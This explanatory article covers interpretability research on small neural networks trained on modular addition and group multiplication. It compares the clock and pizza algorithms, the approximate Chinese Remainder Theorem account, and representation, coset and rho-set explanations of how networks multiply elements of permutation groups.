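The metrics separate Models A and B clearly, but they are less reliable across many networks. In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) re-evaluated both metrics, computing gradient symmetricity over every combination of a, b and c instead of a random hundred. Networks with constant attention and networks with ordinary attention overlapped substantially, and neither metric could always distinguish them. Simple networks without attention scored near the extremes on both metrics. Those that add the embeddings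 looked most like pizzas, and those that place them side by side looked least like pizzas. The researchers also argue that both transformer designs implement the same algorithm.

### How attention and width decide the method

To find out where networks switch from one method to the other, Zhong and colleagues built networks between Model A and Model B, using a setting called the attention rate to mix constant and ordinary attention. A rate of 0 gives Model A's design, and a rate of 1 gives Model B's. At a rate of 0.3, each attention weight is 0.3 times the value the head computes plus 0.7 times a constant 1.

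They trained one-layer networks at random attention rates, first with embeddings of 128 numbers and then with embeddings of 32 to 512. They discarded runs that did not reach 100% on the held-out pairs. Their main plots also leave out the networks whose embeddings did not form circles, about two thirds of the one-layer networks that reached 100%. Among the remaining networks, those with low attention rates used the pizza algorithm and those with high rates used the clock.

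The boundary between the pizza and clock regions was almost a straight line when attention rate was plotted against width, and wider networks needed a higher attention rate before the clock predominated. The paper's explanation is that widening a network gives its linear layers longer lists of numbers, while each attention weight remains a single number. The linear layers then have more influence, which favours a method without multiplication. This explanation fits the boundary, but the experiment varied only attention rate and width and did not test it separately.

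The boundary led to a successful prediction that a wide enough network would learn the pizza even with ordinary attention. To test this, they trained networks of width 1,024 at an attention rate of 1. After several tries they found one with circular embeddings, a distance irrelevance of 0.156 and a gradient symmetricity of 0.995, which counts as a pizza by their definition. This shows that such pizzas exist, but one network found after several tries is little evidence of how common they are.

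The paper's introduction calls the transitions "sharp", but a later passage describes the change as continuous and suggests that some networks may be hybrids, with some circles working as clocks and others as pizzas. The boundary between the two also depends on the chosen cut-offs. The paper classified networks by whether gradient symmetricity exceeded 98% and whether distance irrelevance was below 0.6, a looser limit than the 0.4 it gives as typical for pizzas.

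Pizzas, clocks and the transition between them still appeared when Zhong and colleagues replaced ReLU with the smoother function GeLU, gave the two numbers separate embeddings, or added an equals sign to the input. They also followed one network with ordinary attention as it trained. Early in training, its logits showed a pizza-like pattern, which gradually faded.

They also trained simpler networks without attention, and how the embeddings entered the network made a large difference. Networks that added the two embeddings and had two layers of neurons were the most pizza-like. A one-layer network that placed the embeddings side by side depended much less on the difference between a and b and was less likely to form circles at all. All these networks learned the same table, so the training data alone did not determine which method a network used. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues describe the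 original result as a seeming counter-example to universality.

### Why a clock and a pizza?

The names describe where each algorithm works in relation to a circle. The clock algorithm works on the rim, and its result is another point there, like the tip of a clock's hand. The pizza algorithm works inside the circle, using midpoints that Zhong and colleagues compare to pepperoni "spread all over a pizza". The pizza is divided into slices, two for each answer. The pizza name fits the geometry better than the calculation, because the network computes a score for every answer instead of looking up a slice. The answer whose slice contains the midpoint gets the highest score.

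"The Clock and the Pizza" calls the pizza method "less intuitive, but comprehensible" without explaining the phrase, though the contrast with the clock makes it fairly clear. Anyone who can tell the time has added hours by moving round a dial, but few people would think of adding 5 and 4 by finding the point halfway between them on the dial and doubling its angle. Oddly, the network's score for a right answer also depends on how far apart the two numbers are, which is unrelated to their sum. Still, every step can be written down with school trigonometry and one approximation, and a reader can check it by hand for a small modulus.

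Later papers kept both names. *Clustering and Alignment* (2024) reports finding the pizza algorithm in its own networks and calls it "unfamiliar, but interpretable". *Provable Benefits of Sinusoidal Activation for Modular Addition* (2025) constructs ReLU networks for modular addition mathematically, without training, and notes that their embedding weights resemble those of the pizza algorithm. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) credits Zhong and colleagues with naming the clock and discovering the pizza, and *Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry* (2026) uses "Clock" for the method Nanda and colleagues found.

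## Are the clock and the pizza really two algorithms?

In 2025, researchers based mainly at McGill University in Montreal argued that the clock and the pizza are one algorithm. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, by McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, proposes that networks of many designs follow a single template, which it calls the approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues then compared the internal geometry of the two kinds of network and concluded that the supposed clock networks contain pizzas. *Unifying Mechanistic Interpretations of Neural Networks Trained on Modular Addition*, a conference abstract by Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, combines the two arguments.

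They were concerned with the universality hypothesis. If two small networks trained on the same table can learn unrelated methods, a large language model might contain many unrelated circuits for a single task, and finding one would reveal little about the others.

### One wave for each number

The whole argument rests on a model of the individual neuron. A "simple neuron" has the pre-activation

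cos(wa + φ) + cos(wb + ψ)

where w is the angle of one step, as before. The angles φ and ψ are the neuron's phases, which shift the two waves along. Each neuron has one frequency and its own pair of phases. Nothing in the formula multiplies a quantity that depends on a by one that depends on b, so moving a by one step changes the pre-activation by the same amount whatever b is. The clock's coordinate cos(w(a + b)) does not behave like that.

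A school identity turns the sum of the two waves into a product:

2 cos((w(a − b) + φ − ψ)/2) × cos((w(a + b) + φ + ψ)/2)

The second factor contains half the angle of the sum. A ReLU's output is half its input plus half the input's absolute value, and taking the absolute value doubles the angle, as in the pizza algorithm. The neuron's output therefore contains a wave in w(a + b).

The first factor decides how strong that wave is. If φ equals ψ in every neuron, the factor is cos(w(a − b)/2) throughout the network, and all the neurons go quiet on the same pairs. Adding up many such neurons, with phases spread evenly round the circle, gives answer c a score proportional to

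|cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

This is the pizza formula. If φ and ψ are unrelated, each neuron's output is near zero on different pairs, and the factor averages about 0.64 for every pair. The result is then proportional to cos(w(a + b − c)), which is the clock formula. One kind of neuron can therefore produce either pattern of scores, and a network can produce the clock pattern without its attention heads adding two angles.

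McCracken and colleagues tested the neuron model by replacing first-layer neurons in trained networks with fitted simple neurons. They did this for ten random starts at each point on a large grid of learning rates and weight decays, and over much of the grid the networks still answered every test sum correctly. In networks without attention, the replacement also worked in deeper layers. Transformers with several layers also needed waves in a + b after the first layer. The fits improved as layers grew from 512 to 16,384 neurons.

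In an experiment with 100,000 random starts and a modulus of 91, about a quarter of the networks contained "fine-tuning" neurons, which mix several frequencies instead of using just one. The researchers deleted these neurons in only one network, and its accuracy barely changed.

The McGill group's fits are compatible with those of Nanda and colleagues, although the group presents them as a contrast. Nanda and colleagues fitted a neuron's output with formulas that include products of a wave in a and a wave in b. The simple-neuron formula describes the neuron's input, and the ReLU between input and output creates the products.

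The model also accounts for some networks that Zhong and colleagues left out of their main plots because the embeddings did not form circles. When McCracken and colleagues plotted the main directions of one network's embedding in pairs, two directions with the same frequency gave a circle, and two with different frequencies gave a looping curve. At least some non-circular embeddings therefore come from plotting two waves of different frequencies against each other.

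### A disc or a doughnut

Zhong and colleagues expected neurons to receive a midpoint inside the circle in pizza networks and a single point on its rim in clock networks. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues proved a theorem about what simple neurons can receive. For each pair (a, b), they treat the pre-activations of all first-layer neurons that share a frequency as the coordinates of one point, and the theorem describes the shape that these points form.

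If the two phases of every neuron are equal, each pre-activation is a weighted sum of only two numbers:

(cos(wa) + cos(wb), sin(wa) + sin(wb))

This is twice the midpoint in the pizza algorithm, so the points fill a flat disc. If the phases are independent, the neurons need all four numbers:

(cos(wa), sin(wa), cos(wb), sin(wb))

These points form a torus, the surface of a doughnut. Changing a moves the point around the torus in one direction, and changing b moves it independently in the other. All the points are equally far from the centre, so no pair of inputs gives a weak signal.

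Adding the first coordinate to the third and the second to the fourth turns the torus into the disc. For 5 + 4 modulo 7 at frequency 1, the torus point (−0.223, −0.975, −0.901, −0.434) becomes (−1.124, −1.409), which is twice the midpoint calculated for the pizza. The disc is therefore a flattened torus, or a linear projection of it. Flattening loses information. It puts 5 + 4 and 4 + 5 on the same spot, which is harmless, but it also causes the pizza's weakness with nearly opposite numbers.

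The theorem assumes that the neurons are simple, that the phases for a and b follow the same distribution, and that these phases are not confined to a few values. Under these assumptions, the clock's single point on the rim cannot occur. The simple-neuron formula alone rules it out, because a wave in a plus a wave in b cannot equal cos(w(a + b)). The theorem shows what follows if neurons are simple, so the case against the clock depends on how well real neurons fit the formula.

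### Looking inside the 2023 networks

Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues downloaded Model A and Model B, the pizza and clock networks that Zhong and colleagues had released. For one frequency in each, they used principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of points varies most. In both networks, two directions accounted for more than 99% of the variance, and the plotted points formed nearly identical discs. A network that adds the two embeddings gave the same shape. A network that places them side by side needed four directions, each with about a quarter of the variance, as a torus requires.

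The evidence against a clock is that the points fill the inside of the circle. The 99% figure alone would not rule out a clock, since a circle also lies flat in two dimensions, but it does limit how far the phases can differ. By the simple-neuron formula, a gap of δ between a neuron's two phases puts a fraction sin²(δ/2) of its variance outside the plane of the disc, so 1% corresponds to a typical gap of about 11 degrees.

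They then trained many more networks with one hidden layer and a modulus of 59. For each neuron, they recorded the pair (a, b) on which it was most active. A neuron with equal phases peaks where a equals b. They report 703 networks in total across four designs in the main text, but 703 of each design in two appendices, which would make 2,812.

They compared the designs using the maximum mean discrepancy, which measures how far apart two distributions are and is zero when they are identical. The last column of the table gives the discrepancy between the distribution of peaks in each design and that in networks with ordinary attention.

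| Design | Where neurons peak | Usual first-layer shape | Discrepancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary attention ("clock") | Mostly near a = b | Disc | – |
| Constant attention ("pizza") | Mostly near a = b | Disc | 0.034 |
| Embeddings added, no attention | On a = b | Disc | 0.124 |
| Embeddings side by side, no attention | Widely spread | Torus | 0.172 |

Networks with the two kinds of attention are much closer to each other than to the other designs. The two still differ by more than chance would produce, and networks with ordinary attention had slightly more neurons away from the a = b line.

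To follow the shapes through deeper networks, the researchers calculated Betti numbers, which count a shape's connected pieces, loops and enclosed hollows. A disc has one piece and no loops or hollows, written (1, 0, 0). A circle has one piece and one loop, (1, 1, 0), and a torus has one piece, two loops and one hollow, (1, 2, 1). They trained 100 networks of each kind with one, two and three layers.

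In the first layer, networks with either kind of attention and those that add the embeddings mostly had discs. From the second layer on, these networks had either discs or circles. Networks with side-by-side embeddings went straight from a torus to a circle. The answers form a circle because the numbers modulo 59 wrap around. To get there from a disc, a network has to open a hole, whereas a torus already has one.

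The method sometimes misses small holes. It classified some networks' logits as discs when they should form circles. In every such case the researchers checked by hand, the hole was there but too small for the method to find. Some of the discs in the middle layers may therefore be rings with small holes.

Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude from these results that the clock is "theoretically plausible" but that "it does not occur naturally in practice". They mean the clock as Zhong and colleagues described it, with the angles already added when the signal reaches the neurons.

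### Evidence that the two kinds still differ

Some of the same paper's results are evidence against treating the two kinds of network as identical. In networks with ordinary attention, a few first-layer neurons combine the simple pattern with a second term, a wave in a + b, which is the product the clock needs. Attention supplies this product, but the researchers describe attention as a weak non-linearity that cannot supply it to every neuron.

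Gradient symmetricity, one of the two metrics that Zhong and colleagues introduced, still separates the two kinds of attention as groups, although individual networks overlap. The discrepancy is 0.775 on this metric, which the paper's own table labels a very strong difference, and 0.208 on distance irrelevance, the other metric. The paper nevertheless concludes that the two kinds are "very close to each other under all metrics".

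Model B is also hard to explain. If nearly all its neurons have nearly equal phases, its scores on a single circle should weaken as a and b move apart. Yet with only one circle of its embedding left, its accuracy did not depend on a − b. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues give two reasons why some networks with ordinary attention have a high distance irrelevance. Some frequencies may give strong scores for pairs where others give weak ones, or the neurons may have moved away from equal phases. The first reason cannot apply when only one circle is left, and the second fits poorly with a disc that carries 99% of the variance. The few neurons with a wave in a + b might be responsible, but the paper does not measure their share of the scores.

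The group's own position also varies between texts. In May 2025, McCracken and colleagues wrote that "very different pizza or clock circuits" could compute the same features. The conference abstract describes both patterns in both kinds of transformer, with pizza neurons in the first layer and clock-like waves in a + b in the later layers and the logits. The December paper states that the clock does not occur. The abstract's version fits the evidence best, since even a pizza network's final scores depend on w(a + b − c).

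### The approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem

The May paper's larger claim is about what all the frequencies do together. The Chinese Remainder Theorem is an old result about recovering a number from its remainders. Suppose a number below 35 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 5 and 2 when divided by 7. The first condition allows 3, 8, 13, 18, 23, 28 and 33, and the second allows 2, 9, 16, 23 and 30. Only 23 is in both lists. The theorem guarantees exactly one match below 35 for any pair of remainders, because 5 and 7 share no factor greater than 1.

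The remainders can also be added separately. For example, 23 + 19 is 42, or 7 modulo 35. The number 19 leaves remainders of 4 modulo 5 and 5 modulo 7. Adding these to the remainders of 23, which are 3 and 2, gives 7 in both cases, which reduces to 2 modulo 5 and 0 modulo 7. The only number from 0 to 34 with those remainders is 7.

A wave can represent a remainder. With a modulus of 35, a wave of frequency 7 repeats every five numbers, so it has the same height at 3, 8, 13 and the rest of the first list. Such a list is called a coset, a set of numbers separated by a fixed step that divides the modulus. A neuron with this frequency can detect that the answer is in the first list, and a neuron with frequency 5 can do the same for the second. Their combined outputs single out one number.

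McCracken and colleagues at first expected networks with composite moduli to learn exactly this. The networks often learned one frequency that divided the modulus, but they also learned others that did not. The researchers found no meaningful difference between the two kinds of neuron, so they loosened the idea. With a prime modulus such as 59, no wave repeats exactly before 59, but some come close. One of Model A's frequencies is 44, which is equivalent here to 15 because 44 + 15 = 59. Fifteen cycles in 59 numbers make one cycle every 3.93, so numbers four apart sit next to each other on the circle, and a wave that peaks at 20 is still at 99% of its height at 16 and 24.

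An approximate coset is a run of such neighbours, for example 12, 16, 20, 24 and 28. Each frequency narrows the answer down to a different run. The network adds the scores from all the frequencies, as in the table for 5 + 4 modulo 7, and the right answer is the number with the highest total. The network does not compute an exact intersection of the runs.

The exact theorem splits a modulus n into at most about log n parts, and the group argues that networks need a similar number of frequencies. They suppose that a network picks m frequencies at random and ask when the right answer will beat every rival by more than δm. By their calculation, this happens with probability at least ρ if

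m > (2 ln n − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1)

With δ of about 0.156 and ρ of one half, the condition reduces to m > ln n. For a modulus of 113, ln n is 4.7, so the main network of Nanda and colleagues, which used five frequencies, meets the condition. Their four other networks for the same modulus used only three or four, so the condition is not necessary. The proof relies on an approximation that the researchers admit is poor for some values, and they say it is unclear which δ and ρ suit real networks.

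The claim about the growth rate was better supported. The researchers trained transformers with moduli from 7 to 4,013, and the number of frequencies closely followed a logarithmic curve for both kinds of attention. Networks with one layer and no trainable embedding are an exception and use nearly every available frequency. Adding a layer or a trainable embedding cuts the number sharply, and the researchers say they don't know why.

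It is harder to test whether the theory supports a remainder-like method. A wave is positive on half of its circle, and any half is a run of neighbours, so every wave-shaped neuron is active on an approximate coset. The researchers acknowledge this, crediting the simplicity of their proof to their "very powerful definition". Showing that neurons are active on approximate cosets therefore adds little to showing that they are waves.

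The networks' choice of frequencies could have tested the theory, but the group counts opposite results in its favour. With a modulus of 66, networks preferred frequencies that give exact cosets, and the group calls this strong evidence for the theory. With a modulus of 91, 100,000 networks showed no such preference, and the group calls this strong evidence that networks learn the same thing for prime and composite moduli.

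### What the names refer to

Zhong and colleagues identify a pizza mainly by its scores, whereas Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues look at the input to the first layer of neurons. A network can therefore count as a clock by its scores and a pizza by its first-layer input, as Model B does. People would have to agree on which part of the network the name describes before further measurements of Model B could settle which name is right.

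McCracken and colleagues compare their template to breadth-first search, a standard way of exploring a network of linked points. Two programs can store the points still to be explored differently, one in a queue and the other in a linked list, and still carry out the same search. They also refer to the neuroscientist David Marr, who distinguished the problem a system solves, the method it uses, and the physical machinery. Looking back, they place their approximate theorem at the level of the problem, but the word "algorithm" in their title would normally belong to the level of the method, where the pizza and the clock were supposed to differ.

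The later paper has a similar difficulty. It treats all the designs as one algorithm because each turns a torus into a circle, and it includes the network with side-by-side embeddings, although that network's first layer has a different shape. But a pair of positions on a circle is already a point on a torus, and their sum is a point on a circle, so turning the first into the second is modular addition itself. Any network that places its inputs on circles and gets the sums right must do this in some way, so this kind of agreement is nearly guaranteed.

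The phases offer a more useful distinction. They determine whether nearly opposite numbers produce a weak signal, they can be measured, and they vary by degrees. They also group the networks differently from the 2023 names, putting both kinds of transformer together and the network with side-by-side embeddings apart.

A fairly good fit between a formula and a network's logits does not establish that the network uses that formula. In *Grokking Can Be Steered*, Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026) trained networks on addition modulo 31 with different learning rules. To check that the networks had all learned the same method, they first generated artificial logits from the clock and pizza formulas. Each formula explained 0.81 of the variance of the other's logits. The exact overlap is 8/π², which is why the clock formula had also fitted Model A's logits fairly well.

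Sager and colleagues used two checks that distinguish the formulas. Adding pizza terms to a fit that already contained the clock terms raised the explained variance by at most 0.0012 in their trained networks, compared with 0.19 for artificial pizza logits. Distance irrelevance was between 0.976 and 0.990 in the main comparison, well inside the range that Zhong and colleagues give for clocks. Sager and colleagues conclude that none of their networks uses the pizza algorithm. The clock terms alone explained 90% of the logits' variance under one of the three rules in that comparison, but only 42% to 57% under the other two. Even under those two, a function fitted with the clock terms classified every held-out pair correctly.

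Each of their networks has two hidden layers of 256 ReLU neurons and receives the two numbers side by side, with separate weights for each, so a neuron's two phases need not be equal. This design is closest to the one in which Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues found a torus, and unrelated phases would produce exactly these clock-like scores. The result is good evidence against the pizza in networks of this type, but it does not show that attention adds angles in a transformer, because these networks have no attention.

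## How do networks multiply the elements of a group?

Modular addition is one of a large family of tasks, many of which don't involve numbers on a circle. Chughtai and colleagues used this family to test universality, and proposed that networks solve all of these tasks with a single method. A second team trained the same kind of network on some of the same tasks and reached a different conclusion about how the network solves them.

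### Six ways to rearrange three objects

There are six ways to rearrange three objects in places 1, 2 and 3. You can leave them all where they are, swap two of them (three ways), or move all three (two ways). The forward cycle moves the object in place 1 to place 2, the one in place 2 to place 3, and the one in place 3 to place 1. The backward cycle undoes this.

Doing one of the six rearrangements after another always gives one of the six. Mathematicians write ab for "do b, then a". Let a swap places 1 and 2, and let b swap places 2 and 3. Under ab, the object in place 1 stays there and then moves to place 2. The object in place 2 moves to place 3 and stays there. The object in place 3 moves to place 2 and then to place 1. So ab is the forward cycle. Doing a first and then b gives the backward cycle, so the order matters, unlike in addition.

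A group is a set with a rule for combining any two members into a member of the set. One member, the identity, changes nothing, every member has an inverse that undoes it, and a(bc) always equals (ab)c. The numbers modulo p form a cyclic group under addition. For other groups, people usually call the combining "multiplying", even when no numbers are involved. The six rearrangements of three objects form the group S3. The 120 rearrangements of five objects form S5, whose multiplication table has 14,400 entries.

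### Rearrangements as matrices

A group representation assigns a matrix to each element so that multiplying two elements' matrices gives the matrix of their product. The elements of S3 are the rearrangements of three objects, such as the corners of an equilateral triangle. Each rearrangement of the corners is a rotation or reflection of the triangle, so a 2 × 2 matrix can represent it.

If corner 1 points right and the others follow anticlockwise, swapping 2 and 3 reflects the triangle top to bottom. The matrix for this swap has rows (1, 0) and (0, −1). The matrix for swapping 1 and 2 has rows (−0.5, 0.866) and (0.866, 0.5). Multiplying the second matrix by the first gives rows (−0.5, −0.866) and (0.866, −0.5). This is a rotation by 120 degrees, which matches the forward cycle produced by swapping 2 and 3 and then 1 and 2.

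S3 can also be written as 3 × 3 matrices that shuffle three coordinates. These matrices never move the point (1, 1, 1), so this representation splits into a part that does nothing and the 2 × 2 triangle matrices. A representation that cannot be split in this way is irreducible. S3 has three irreducible representations: the triangle matrices, the trivial representation and the sign representation. The trivial representation assigns 1 to every element. The sign representation assigns 1 to rearrangements that take an even number of swaps (doing nothing and the two cycles) and −1 to the three swaps.

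The trace of a matrix is the sum of the entries on its diagonal, from top left to bottom right. The character of a representation is the list of the traces of its matrices, one for each element. For the triangle matrices, the trace is 2 for the identity (doing nothing), −1 for each cycle and 0 for each swap. The identity has the largest trace because no diagonal entry of a rotation or reflection matrix can exceed 1, and only the identity matrix has all 1s on its diagonal.

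### Scoring answers with a trace

Chughtai and colleagues used this fact in an algorithm they called group composition via representations. It turns a and b into the matrices ρ(a) and ρ(b), where ρ (rho) is a chosen representation, and multiplies them to get ρ(ab). It then gives each candidate answer c the score

trace of ρ(ab) ρ(c⁻¹)

where c⁻¹ is the inverse of c. If c is the right answer, the two matrices cancel to the identity, which has the largest trace. The network can store the matrices for the inverses in its output weights, so the last step is an ordinary weighted sum.

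For the two swaps above, the right answer is the forward cycle. The triangle matrices give it a score of 2, the three swaps 0, and the other two candidates −1. The sign representation alone cannot determine the answer, but adding it to the triangle scores increases the right answer's lead.

| Candidate answer | Triangle matrices | Sign | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Forward cycle** | **2** | **1** | **3** |
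| Do nothing | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| Backward cycle | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| Swap 1 and 2 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| Swap 1 and 3 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| Swap 2 and 3 | 0 | −1 | −1 |

In modular addition, a representation turns the number a into a rotation by the angle wa, given by the matrix with rows (cos(wa), −sin(wa)) and (sin(wa), cos(wa)). Multiplying the matrices for a and b reproduces the angle-addition identities. The trace of a rotation by w(a + b − c) is 2 cos(w(a + b − c)), which is twice the score in Fourier multiplication, and each key frequency is a separate irreducible representation. The algorithm Nanda and colleagues found is therefore a special case of multiplying group elements through representations.

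The main idea came at least partly from people who knew the mathematics. The paper credits Joe Benton and Sam Marks with seeing the link to representation theory in the party conversation that started the project. It also credits Marks with the core of the algorithm.

### Evidence for the matrices

Chughtai and colleagues studied one network for S5 in detail. It has one layer of 128 ReLU neurons, and it embeds a and b separately because their order matters. The network uses two of S5's seven irreducible representations, the sign and the "standard" representation. The standard representation is the five-object version of the triangle matrices. It treats the objects as five evenly spaced points in four dimensions, so its matrices are 4 × 4.

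The characters of these two representations explained 84.8% of the variance of the logits, and replacing the logits with an approximation built from those characters lowered the test loss by 70%. The matrices of the two representations have 16 + 1 = 17 entries in total. Combinations of those entries accounted for practically all of both input embeddings and about 94% of the output weights, whereas arbitrary weights could have needed all 120 available directions.

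Seven neurons carried the sign representation, 119 carried the standard representation, and two never fired. In the outputs of the standard neurons, ρ(ab), the product that the algorithm needs, accounted for only 11.3% of the variance. ρ(a) and ρ(b) together accounted for 76.7%, and 12.1% matched none of these. Deleting the ρ(ab) part raised the loss from 2.38 × 10⁻⁶ to 7.55, worse than the 4.79 that guessing gives. Deleting the other parts made no difference.

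They then trained networks on seven groups, with four random starts for each of two designs. The groups were two cyclic groups, S5, S6, A5 (the even rearrangements of five objects), and two dihedral groups (the rotations and reflections of regular polygons with 59 and 61 sides). In the dihedral networks, the key representations explained 97% to 99.7% of the embeddings and output weights, and ρ(ab) made up 11% to 12% of the neuron outputs. These figures are close to those for S5.

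This is good evidence that representations describe what the weights contain. The evidence that the network multiplies matrices is weaker. Chughtai and colleagues recovered the matrix ρ(ab) almost exactly from the neurons by a change of coordinates, but that shows only that the neurons encode ρ(ab). A network could compute it without multiplying matrices, and the paper's explanation of how ReLU neurons would do the multiplication covers only one-dimensional representations.

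### The same networks read as cosets

Stander, Yu and colleagues (2024) repeated this set-up for S5 and S6 in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*. Apart from the sign of a permutation, they found no evidence that the networks stored or multiplied matrices. They concluded that the networks use subgroups instead.

A subgroup is a subset that is a group in its own right. In S3, the two rearrangements that leave place 3 alone, doing nothing and swapping 1 and 2, form a subgroup H. A coset is the set you get by multiplying every member of a subgroup by one fixed element, on either the left or the right. The coset xH contains the rearrangements that send place 3 to one particular place, and the coset Hy contains those that send one particular place to place 3.

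If a is in xH and b is in Hy, then ab is in xHy, because the two middle factors combine into a single member of H. In S3, xHy has two elements, so knowing the two cosets rules out four of the six answers. In the running example, b sends place 2 to place 3 and a leaves place 3 alone, so ab sends 2 to 3 and must be either the forward cycle or the swap of 2 and 3. The subgroup that leaves place 1 alone gives another pair of candidates, the forward cycle and the swap of 1 and 2. The product is the forward cycle, the only element in both pairs.

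In the networks, each neuron tests one fact about the product. One neuron that Stander and colleagues describe tests whether ab, which applies b and then a, moves the object in place 5 to place 1. Its input from a is 4, 2, 0, −2 or −4, depending on whether the object that a moves to place 1 comes from place 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5. Its input from b is −4, −2, 0, 2 or 4, depending on whether b moves the object in place 5 to place 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5. The two inputs sum to zero exactly when b moves the object to the place from which a then moves it to place 1.

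If the total is positive, the neuron fires, and its output weights raise the scores of answers that do not move j to i. If the total is negative, the ReLU outputs zero, just as it does for a match, so the network needs another neuron with the signs reversed. With five objects, there are 25 facts of the form "ab moves j to i", and together they identify every element of S5.

Stander and colleagues measured how well a neuron fits a subgroup by adding up the variance of its input within each coset and dividing by the input's total variance. The result is zero if the neuron receives the same value throughout each coset. S5 has 156 subgroups and S6 has 1,455, so a program could try them all. Across 128 networks for S5 and 100 for S6, over 99.2% of neurons scored below 1 for some subgroup, and the vast majority scored below 10⁻⁶. A score just under 1 means little, but one below 10⁻⁶ is hard to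 get by chance. Removing the neurons that scored 1 or more did not change the accuracy of 126 of the 128 S5 networks, and it lowered the accuracy of the other two to 99% and 98%.

### Why the evidence fitted both accounts

The logits cannot be used to tell the two accounts apart. Suppose a network scores each candidate c by counting the facts of the form "moves j to i" that c shares with ab. In S3, the right answer shares three, the three candidates that differ from it by a swap share one each, and the other two share none. Subtracting 1 from every score changes no answer or probability and gives 2, 0, 0, 0, −1 and −1, which are the traces of the triangle matrices. Stander and colleagues prove a more general connection between shared cosets and characters. We would therefore expect the logits to correlate strongly with the characters under either method.

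The weights are ambiguous too. A function that is constant on the cosets of a subgroup can be written as a combination of matrix entries from a limited set of representations, and for some subgroups that set is very small. A network built from cosets would therefore also seem to concentrate on a few representations.

Stander and colleagues found patterns that matrix multiplication would not predict, most importantly the near-constant values on cosets. The output weights of neurons for the same coset also had an average correlation of 81.4%. The correlation was −0.2% for neurons whose subgroups were different but of the same type, such as "leaves place 1 alone" and "leaves place 2 alone".

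They also changed the networks deliberately and compared the results with their theory's predictions, but these experiments turned out to be weak tests. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) set out to reconcile the two accounts in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, and made the same changes to networks that add modulo 53. Because 53 is prime, this group's only subgroups are the identity alone and the whole group, so these networks cannot be using cosets.

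| Change | S5 (Stander and colleagues) | Modulo 53 (Wu and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.99% correct | 99.55% correct |
| Exchange the embeddings of a and b | 1% | 3.85% |
| Reverse the sign of one embedding | 0% | 0% |
| Reverse the signs of both | 100% | 99.69% |
| Replace ReLU with the absolute value | 100%, lower loss | 99.88%, lower loss |
| Add noise with mean 1 | 88% | 49.8% |
| Add noise with mean −1 | 98% | 83.2% |

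Every change has the same kind of effect in both groups. Stander and colleagues found it especially strange that replacing ReLU with the absolute value improved the network, and they counted this as evidence for cosets. Wu and colleagues give a simpler explanation, which is that the part of a ReLU's output proportional to its input cancels when the network adds up its neurons, so the replacement roughly doubles the part that remains. The experiments could have refuted the coset account, but their results did little to support it over other accounts.

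### One circuit with both properties

Wu and colleagues studied how the neurons work together. They found that each neuron in these networks has both properties, and that the two earlier teams had each described part of the same circuit. Wu and colleagues call it a ρ-set circuit. A ρ-set is a set of points that the matrices of ρ shuffle among themselves, like the three corners of the triangle.

The circuit for S3 uses an arrow drawn across the triangle and the position of each corner along it. If the arrow is at right angles to the direction of corner 1, the corners lie at 0, 0.87 and −0.87. The circuit has nine neurons, one for each ordered pair of corners (i, j). Each neuron adds two numbers. Input a contributes the position of the corner that a moves to i, and input b contributes minus the position of the corner that b moves j to. The total is zero when these are the same corner, which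 is when ab moves j to i. This is the coset neuron again, with the corner positions as its numbers.

The output weight is −1 for answers that move j to i and 0.5 for all other answers. A neuron that could lower the right answer's score therefore always receives an input of zero and outputs zero, but neurons can still lower the scores of wrong answers.

In the running example, three of the nine neurons fire, with outputs 0.87, 1.73 and 0.87. The correct answer's score is half their sum, 1.73. The table compares the circuit's scores with those from the other two accounts.

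| Candidate answer | Trace of matrices | Shared cosets | ρ-set circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Forward cycle** | **2** | **3** | **1.73** |
| Swap 2 and 3 | 0 | 1 | 0.43 |
| Swap 1 and 3 | 0 | 1 | 0.43 |
| Swap 1 and 2 | 0 | 1 | −0.87 |
| Do nothing | −1 | 0 | −0.87 |
| Backward cycle | −1 | 0 | −0.87 |

The circuit never multiplies two matrices or calculates a trace, but the traces explain 80% of the variance of its scores in this example. The same kind of difference may partly account for the 15% of the S5 logits that the characters did not explain.

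Each neuron's input from a depends only on which corner a moves to i, so it is constant on cosets. It is also a weighted sum of the entries of a's matrix, so it belongs to a single representation. Neither property implies the other. The trace is a sum of matrix entries but is not constant on cosets. A function that is 1 on a coset and 0 elsewhere is constant on cosets, but its average is not zero, so it also contains the trivial representation. Wu and colleagues prove that a function with both properties must have the form they found in the neurons.

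Their account also fills gaps in the earlier ones. Chughtai and colleagues did not explain how the ReLU neurons do the multiplication. Stander and colleagues explained when a neuron receives zero, but many sets of numbers give zero in the right cases. Some of these would make a poor network because they also give almost zero in the wrong cases.

The ρ-set circuit also explains a preference that had puzzled Chughtai and colleagues. In 50 training runs on S5 from different random starts, networks learned the standard representation much more often than another with matrices of the same size. The smallest ρ-set has five points for the standard representation and ten for the other. A full circuit needs a neuron for each pair of points, so the standard representation needs 25 neurons and the other needs 100. None of the 50 networks learned the six-dimensional representation, whose smallest ρ-set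 has 20 points and would need 400 neurons, when each network had only 128.

The sign is simpler, and all three teams agree that the networks compute it. Two ReLU neurons can produce the absolute difference between the signs of a and b, which is 0 if they match and 2 if they don't. Subtracting this difference from 1 gives exactly the product of the signs.

### Turning an explanation into a proof

Two plausible explanations of the same networks had each passed their own team's tests, so Wu and colleagues wanted a stricter test. They reasoned that someone who understands a network should be able to prove how accurate it is without trying every input. They wrote a program that takes a network's weights and a proposed explanation and calculates a guaranteed minimum for the network's accuracy. A wrong explanation can make this minimum too low, but can't raise it above the network's true accuracy.

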